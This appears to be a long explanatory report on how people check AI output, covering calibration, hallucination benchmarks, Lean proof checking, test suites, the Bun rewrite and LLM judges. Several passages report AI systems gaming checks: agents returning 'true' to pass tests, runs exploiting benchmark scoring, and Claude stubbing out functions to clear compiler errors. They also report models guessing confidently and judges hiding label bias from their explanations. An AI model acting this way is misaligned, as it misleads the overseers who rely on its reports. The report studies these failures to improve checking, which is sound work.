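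If a model's average success rate is 99% and its runs are independent, it must succeed on all five runs for at least 95% of tasks, leaving little for a consistency test to find. If the average is 60%, it could succeed on all five runs for anywhere from 8% to 60% of tasks. The objection is therefore weaker at 60% and grows stronger as accuracy on a particular job approaches 100%. Even then, somebody may need to find the remaining mistakes.

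Rabanser and colleagues also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be of little use.

### Ten answers and three kinds of confidence

A model's stated confidence can help find its mistakes only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. The three models in the table give the same ten answers, seven of them correct, but state different levels of confidence.

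| Answers | Correct? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Yes | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | 70% | 40% | 99% |
| 8 to 10 | No | 70% | 40% | 95% |

Model A gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence scores are useless for finding errors, because they are all the same. Model B is also perfectly calibrated. All five of its answers with 100% confidence are right, as are two of the five with 40% confidence. Checking only the 40% answers will catch all three errors.

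Model C is badly calibrated, because its average confidence is 98% but three of its ten answers are wrong. However, its confidence is lower on every wrong answer than on any right one, so someone who checks only the answers below 97% will find all three errors and read no correct answers.

Researchers usually measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, Model B scores 0.86 and Model C scores 1. The confidence part of Rabanser and colleagues' overall score instead uses the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and Model C does worst at 0.27, compared with 0.21 for Model A and 0.12 for Model B. A model can therefore get a better Brier score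 than another even when its confidence ratings are much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Poor calibration does cause trouble when people take stated confidence literally. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that automatically blocks a code change whenever an agent is more than 85% confident it has found a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, the rule blocks dozens of sound changes. The team can correct this by checking a sample and moving the threshold, but moving the threshold would not help with Model A.

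In these tests, calibration (how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds) improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination (how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures) generally improved on the airline tasks, but not on the open-ended GAIA tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

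### Reviewing only the doubtful letters

The confidence level below which a person should review the model's label depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the company's model has labelled 10,000 letters, 500 of them wrongly, and a check of its past labels has shown how its error rate varies with its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Letters | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
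| 99% or more | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% |
| 90% to 99% | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| Below 90% | 800 | 400 | 50% |

If a person can check a letter for $1 and catch every error, the company can weigh the cost of checking against the cost of errors for each group. The next table gives the total cost of the checks and the remaining errors.

| Cost of one error | Review nothing | Review below 90% | Review below 99% | Review everything |
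|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,000 | $1,800 | $2,400 | $10,000 |
| $100 | $50,000 | $10,800 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | $100,800 | $42,000 | $10,000 |

When an error costs $10, the best threshold is 90%. The company reads 800 letters instead of 10,000 and accepts 100 errors. When an error costs $100, the best threshold rises to 99%. At $1,000, the company should read everything, because even the most confident labels are wrong too often.

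If the model had attached "95%" to every letter, the company could only have read all the letters, none of them or a random selection. Its lowest costs in the three cases would have been $5,000, $10,000 and $10,000. Good discrimination therefore saves a lot of money when errors are cheap or moderately expensive, but none in the third case, where human review matters most. In that case, the company needs a very low error rate among the model's most confident answers, which a good discrimination score doesn't guarantee.

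Showing that the rate is low enough also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that fewer than one confident label in 1,000 is wrong, someone would have to check about 3,000 such labels and find no errors.

### Why models guess

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The chatbot would have avoided the dispute by referring him to the airline's staff.

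In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that developers have taught models to guess in such cases. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. They set out the argument more fully in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

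Their explanation begins with the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't infer a person's birthday from patterns if the text mentions it only once. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified conditions, that a model's error rate on such facts at this stage should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

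Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

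Two small OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above L ÷ (1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1 point, above 75% when it is 3 points, and above 90% when it is 9 points.

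When the two small models were told that there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and scored slightly higher than o4-mini. Four larger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, were told to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right. All four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

### Asking twice

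Comparing two independent answers gave a better signal. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the software replaced the answer with "I don't know". The table gives approximate percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, after comparison | Wrong, after comparison |
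|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The comparison removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and about a third from Claude Opus 4.5. Every model also lost some right answers, so all four would rank lower with it on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. The models gave most of the remaining wrong answers twice, and asking again is unlikely to expose those.

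These results show that the usual scoring penalises a method that reduces errors. They don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that scoring. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be.

Some evidence suggests that changing the reward used in training can reduce wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model also earned a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward for this significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

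More capable models will still sometimes need to decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

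In November 2025, models typically guessed when they didn't know an answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, with 53% accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 88%. The rate was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4.

Google's models have since come to hallucinate much less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of the test, gives hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions don't explain the improvement.

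By contrast, the hallucination rates of Anthropic's models rose for part of the year. Claude Opus 5's rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, but hallucinated at a rate of 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5.

Going by the October scores, Fable 5.1 would get about 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 59 right and 5 wrong, and would decline most of the rest. About 93% of the answers Carbon gives are right, compared with 76% for Fable. Fable gives nine more right answers but about 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who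 won't check any answers, though someone who checks them all might reasonably prefer Fable.

Carbon's results are encouraging because it often declines to answer and is usually right when it answers. A model can decline often and still give unreliable answers, as GPT-5.2's results on Oolong showed.

Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticise are also changing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. With those weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and answers half of the others wrongly can expect a guess to raise its score only if the guess is more than about 77% likely to be right.

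A model can decline a short factual question more easily than a request for a long, researched answer, which can mix true and false claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from February 2026 with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, web search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of the content still lacked support from the source it cited. A check that only confirmed that each source exists would therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

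## What do proof checkers and test suites guarantee?

A validator can confirm that a plan works only if someone has described every possible action in a formal language. Proof checkers do the same job for mathematical proofs, and in November 2026 they confirmed an AI-written proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1859. Most software has no formal description of what it should do, so programmers rely on tests, which are a weaker check.

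### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an even number is even. An even number n equals 2k for some whole number k. So n² equals 2k × 2k, or 2 × (2k²), which is even by definition. In Lean, each of these steps must be justified by a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

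A proof checker applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model wrote the steps. Subramanian's *Lecture 14* (2026) describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times) points out that the same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them.

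People still have to check some things after Lean's kernel accepts a proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. An author can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, so anyone who adds a conjecture as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. An author can also fill a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A single command reveals any added axioms and any use of "sorry", but no command can check whether the formal statement means what its title suggests, so a person has to read it.

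In an April 2025 exchange in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had shown Lean users a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis conceded that the first version had been more of a sketch, and offered a new one without added axioms or placeholders.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. This function is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read.

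The communities that maintain Lean and its library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They confirmed that every file compiled, that the statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The communities also guarded against faults in the checking itself. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in a project could spoil its verification. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities therefore ran their checkers on an inert export, which kept them away from any such code. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar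 la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a separate check in which someone rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got a byte-for-byte identical proof file.

These checks establish that the code proves the statement named the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. That statement matches the real Riemann hypothesis only if its definitions are correct. For example, the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … defines the zeta function only in the part of the plane where the sum converges, and mathematicians extend the function to the rest by other means. By convention, Lean gives a sum that doesn't converge the value 0. If Mathlib used the sum as the definition everywhere, the function would be zero throughout the region that matters, and Lean would accept a valid proof that the "Riemann hypothesis" was false.

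There are good reasons to trust Mathlib's definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they developed the theory of the zeta function and wrote the formal statement of the hypothesis. This was more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen a convenient version. The same project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a well-known nineteenth-century result, which would have been difficult if the definition were badly wrong. After the new proof appeared, people used computers to verify some of its consequences for how primes are distributed, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A statement purely about primes is useful here because readers can understand it without relying on anyone's definition of the zeta function.

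On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, also written with Claude. One is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors, according to the article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sernau's team could replace almost the whole proof without risking its correctness, because checkers could confirm that the new code proved the same theorems.

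No mathematician had read all of the compact version when it came out, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. This matters only to someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, not just whether it is. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human yet understood the original proof.

A later result required more checking by people. On November 29, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of functions. The extension relies on three outside theorems, added as axioms. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed that the code compiled and used exactly those three axioms, but someone still had to compare each one with the published theorem it was supposed to represent.

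### Why tests are weaker

Lean can also verify software, if someone writes a formal statement of what the program should do. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on verified software and proved that the translations were faithful. The models completed 97% on their own. People then solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models finished the rest. The team estimates that the whole job would have taken people more than two and a half person-years. Software generated the definition of a correct translation for each statement, so nobody had to write each one by hand.

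Most programs don't come with a description precise enough to check them against in this way. The software needed to write such descriptions is also at an early stage. *CSLib* (2026), a project to build a computer-science library for Lean, calls the existing base of knowledge "quite limited".

Programmers usually rely on a test suite instead. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even a function that adds two whole numbers, each up to about four billion, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

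Wrong code can therefore pass, and the risk grows when an agent keeps trying until a program passes. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones. If half of the agent's attempts are correct, about 98% of the programs that pass will be correct. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in 100 is correct, the figure falls to about a third. With a sound verifier, every program that passes would be correct in both cases, although the agent would need many more attempts at the hard task.

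This calculation assumes that the agent's wrong attempts pass by chance. Agents sometimes satisfy the test without doing the task, like the StrongDM agents whose code just returned "true". When METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may have exploited the scoring. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. So even a benchmark with automatic scoring relies on people to catch some false passes.

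### Code that passes but isn't good enough

A program can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human judgement on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. For each task, the researchers picked one agent's work at random and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. They looked for missing functions, inadequate tests, poor formatting and low code quality, among other faults. The early-2025 agents often wrote working code that the project couldn't use as it stood. According to a comment posted with METR's summary, the study was too small for its exact rates to be taken seriously.

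A newer comparison, from March 2026, used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source software. METR found that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the recent agents' changes that passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 80% of tasks would produce acceptable changes for only about 40% of tasks.

The agent's code might still work in the other 40% of cases. Maintainers reject working code for being hard to read or extend, whether an agent or a person wrote it. In practice, they would usually explain what was wrong and let the author try again. Still, the benchmark score is much higher than the share of work that is ready to use.

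The tests in SWE-bench Verified may also be flawed. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that faults in their design, and the chance that models had seen the answers in training, had made the benchmark a poor measure of the best models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers would have needed about a year. Claude took 11 days and cost around $165,000, with about 64 copies working at once at the peak. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

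Sumner chose Rust partly because its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, also rules out some kinds of error. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, or releasing it twice. In most Rust code, the compiler rejects both errors. It cannot guarantee this in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of the new code.

The compiler can't check whether the new program behaves like the old one, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. The new version eventually passed every test on all six platforms, without anyone deleting or skipping a test.

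Every change also went to at least two other Claude sessions, which saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught some serious bugs in code that had compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner mostly worked on the process instead of correcting code by hand. He spent about three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, he found that copies of Claude were interfering with each other's work and changed their instructions. Later, Claude tried to remove compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and Claude stopped doing this within a few hours. Before accepting the new version, he read much of the code next to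 the original and confirmed that the tests were really running.

Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude translated a check that contained a necessary step. Zig always runs that step, but Rust drops the whole check from the version that users receive, so a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes broke. Another regression occurred because Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.

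All 19 have since been fixed, and Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The old version's tests had missed those bugs too. The team now runs a program that continuously feeds generated inputs to parts of Bun. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

Bun was an unusually good candidate for this approach because the old program showed what the new one should do in almost every situation, and its developers had spent years writing tests. A company that asks an agent for new software to sort complaint letters has no old program or existing tests, so somebody has to decide what the software should do before a test can check it.

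### From the answer to the specification

With a sound check, people need to trust the specification (the formal statement of what counts as a right answer) rather than the answer itself. This helps a great deal when the specification is much shorter than the answer. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to examine a short statement and a set of well-used definitions instead of 17 million lines. It helps less for software with hundreds of special cases, because a full specification may be nearly as long as the program and just as likely to contain mistakes.

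Only some parts of office and research work can be specified in this way.

| Work | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | Every letter has exactly one label; the total matches the labels; a quotation appears word for word in its source | Whether each label is right; whether the quoted clause applies; whether a summary is fair |
| Planning | Every action is legal; the plan reaches the stated goal | Whether the description matches the real world; whether the goal is what the manager wants |
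| Research | A formal proof is valid; the code produces the published figure; a cited paper exists | Whether the experiment tests the hypothesis; whether the data are sound; whether the question is worth asking |

The checks in the middle column can rule out particular errors, but an answer can pass all of them and still be wrong. For example, if a model puts every letter under "late delivery", each letter has exactly one label and the total matches, even if some letters are about something else.

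People can sometimes turn a judgement into something a program can check by making the question more precise, but this may change the question. Suppose the company records when it promised each parcel and when the parcel arrived. A program could then count the late parcels exactly, without reading any letters. But some customers complain about parcels that arrived on the promised day, because they had expected them sooner, and others receive a late parcel and never write. The exact count is better for a manager who wants to improve deliveries, but someone, or something, still needs to read the letters to find out what customers are unhappy about.

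## How well do language models judge the work of other models?

When no program can test an answer, a company can ask another language model to grade it. Suppose the model that sorts the complaint letters also drafts the replies. A program can check whether a reply contains the customer's name, but not whether it is polite or addresses the complaint. A second model can judge both. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM (large language model) judge.

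A judge can score one reply at a time, say from 1 to 10, or it can read two replies to the same letter and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ranking ten models on one letter takes ten calls if the judge scores each reply, but 45 if it compares every pair. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of the method, that scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

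With either method, the company can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives a new delivery date" or "does not promise a refund". Rubrics seem to make judges more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that judges contradicted themselves about 16% less often when they first wrote their own rubric.

A more consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree more with people, though. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compares a judge that uses a rubric with a baseline judge. The researchers showed people only pairs of work on which the two judges disagreed, since the other pairs can't show which judge is closer to people's opinions. People sided with the rubric judge on 63% of these pairs, but that could be due to chance.

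A judge also does better with a correct answer to compare against. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgements. When it had to solve the problem before grading, it made this mistake six times, often because it copied an error from an answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate call and used that solution as a reference, it made the mistake three times.

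### People as the yardstick

Researchers usually validate a model judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and had six models answer them. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

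This doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than a person. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular of two answers 90% of the time. Two people will then agree on 82% of pairs, but a judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with each of them on 90%. A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other just by having typical tastes, and the popular answer can also be wrong.

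Agreement also varied widely around the 85% average. GPT-4 and people agreed on nearly 100% of pairs when one of the two models was much better than the other, but on about 70% when the models were close. A company deciding whether a new version of its model writes slightly better replies would see agreement closer to 70%.

People's verdicts were not firm either. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. They thought it was in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4's verdict may have drawn their attention to things they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive.

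### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who paid no attention to the replies would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the two raters agree only as often as they would by chance, if each gave out their usual mix of verdicts at random.

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of replies. If each passes half the replies, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. If each passes about 82% of the replies, chance agreement rises to about 70%, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.50. The evaluator that approved every letter in the earlier example has a kappa of 0, because chance alone would produce the same 95% agreement.

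Whether a kappa is good depends on how well people agree with each other on the same task. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), the best judge reached a kappa of 0.75 on a set of general questions, where people reached 0.92. On answers to technical support questions, the best judge reached only 0.62, but this is arguably the better result because people reached only 0.56.

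### Twenty-one judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest test of model judges so far, with about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons and measures whether a judge shares people's preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items in subjects such as maths and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer marked as better.

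The table gives kappa for six of the judges, and the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places.

| Judge | MT-Bench (preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench | Verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 25% |
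| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 37% |

The best judges were very good at recognising correct answers and the worst were poor, with scores on JudgeBench ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. The same 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, which measures how well a judge's choices match people's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a company that chose it for its MT-Bench score would have a judge that often approved wrong answers.

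MT-Bench also shows little of the progress models have made as judges. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models' scores rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but only from 0.45 to 0.46 on MT-Bench.

But a newer or larger judge isn't always better. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks more appealing. The largest model was right 67.8% of the time and the smallest 46.3%, but on the general questions the largest scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%. Three different models came first across the study's four datasets, so a company needs to test judges on its own kind of work.

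The JudgeBench scores may understate what current judges can do. Norman and colleagues tested the models in March and April 2026 with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, and stronger models have since replaced those models.

### Where did the ties go?

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues explain that MT-Bench's three verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie) occur about equally often, so chance agreement is about a third. They say that 85% agreement therefore gives a kappa of about 0.48.

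The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. If chance agreement is one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.52 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%, which three equally common verdicts can't produce.

More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues don't state this, but the 2023 results for GPT-4 show how much difference including ties can make. The kappas here are calculated from the agreement figures that Zheng and colleagues published.

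| GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Ties included | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |

These figures reproduce the gap almost exactly. Correcting 85% agreement for chance gives a kappa of 0.70, and including the ties lowers it to 0.49, so the ties account for more than half of the total drop. RewardBench supports this explanation. Its pairs have no ties and the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, so chance agreement is about 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% should then give a kappa of about 0.91, which is close to the published 0.90.

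Norman and colleagues are right that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, but chance agreement is only part of the reason. Judges also differ from people in which answers they rate as equally good. This hardly matters to a company that just wants one acceptable reply, but it matters much more when the company is testing whether a new model is better than the old one. If people rate the two models' replies as equally good for a third of the letters, and the judge consistently scores the new model higher on those because of its style, the new model will seem to have improved when it hasn't.

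The best judge, with a kappa of 0.51, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. With ties included, two people agreed on 63% of the first questions in MT-Bench and 67% of the follow-ups, which gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51.

### Order, length and labels

Features unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, can also sway judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, and Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, did so on 24%. The best judges have improved greatly since then, although JudgeBench pairs are probably easier to tell apart because they have a right answer, while the 2023 pairs were nearly identical.

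Language models still have difficulty judging between answers of similar quality. Feng and colleagues had one model write six answers to each question, then had judges compare every pair in both orders. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges they tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these hard cases. People did no better, contradicting themselves on about a third of pairs on complex tasks. Many developers use judges to make this kind of comparison when they have a model write several answers and keep the best.

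The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. Asking twice in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the most consistent verdicts of any judge that Norman and colleagues reran, but it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. A judge can also look unbiased on average and still be affected by order. MiniMax M2.7 chose the two positions almost equally often on MT-Bench, yet 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped. Some of those changes may have been random, since its verdicts also varied when the order stayed the same.

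Bias toward longer answers used to be a serious problem. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 judged the padded version better 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges they tested, so this bias seems to have nearly disappeared.

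"Nearly gone" may be too optimistic, because a correlation across ordinary answers is an indirect measure. Yang and colleagues added harmless padding to answers and measured how much it changed the verdicts. On a scale where 0 means no effect, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.55 and the much stronger MiniMax models about 0.13. Padding an answer could therefore still raise its score.

False labels can affect verdicts as well. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added a label after each answer, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, then swapped the labels and left the answers unchanged. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. That preference could be reasonable, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. This reason doesn't apply to short stories, but the label still moved GPT-4o's choices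 by 16 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71.

The dates did not appear in either model's explanations of its choices, so someone who read only the explanations would not have discovered the problem. They did appear in 57% of Qwen3-235B's explanations on the factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. All six judges in this study are older models, and each test used only 100 pairs, but removing names, dates and job titles before the judge sees a reply is an easy precaution for a company to take.

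### Do judges favour their own work?

It is harder to tell whether a judge unfairly prefers its own answers, because those answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues compared each judge's preferences with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers had too little data to determine whether the judges were biased towards their own answers. A proper experiment would require rewriting one model's answers in another's style without changing their quality, which is difficult.

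Later work found clearer signs that models prefer text they wrote themselves, and Marioriyad and colleagues cite several such studies from 2024. The medical-image experiment described earlier avoids part of the difficulty of measuring this preference, because every answer in it was wrong. Models still accepted wrong answers more often when they had produced those answers themselves.

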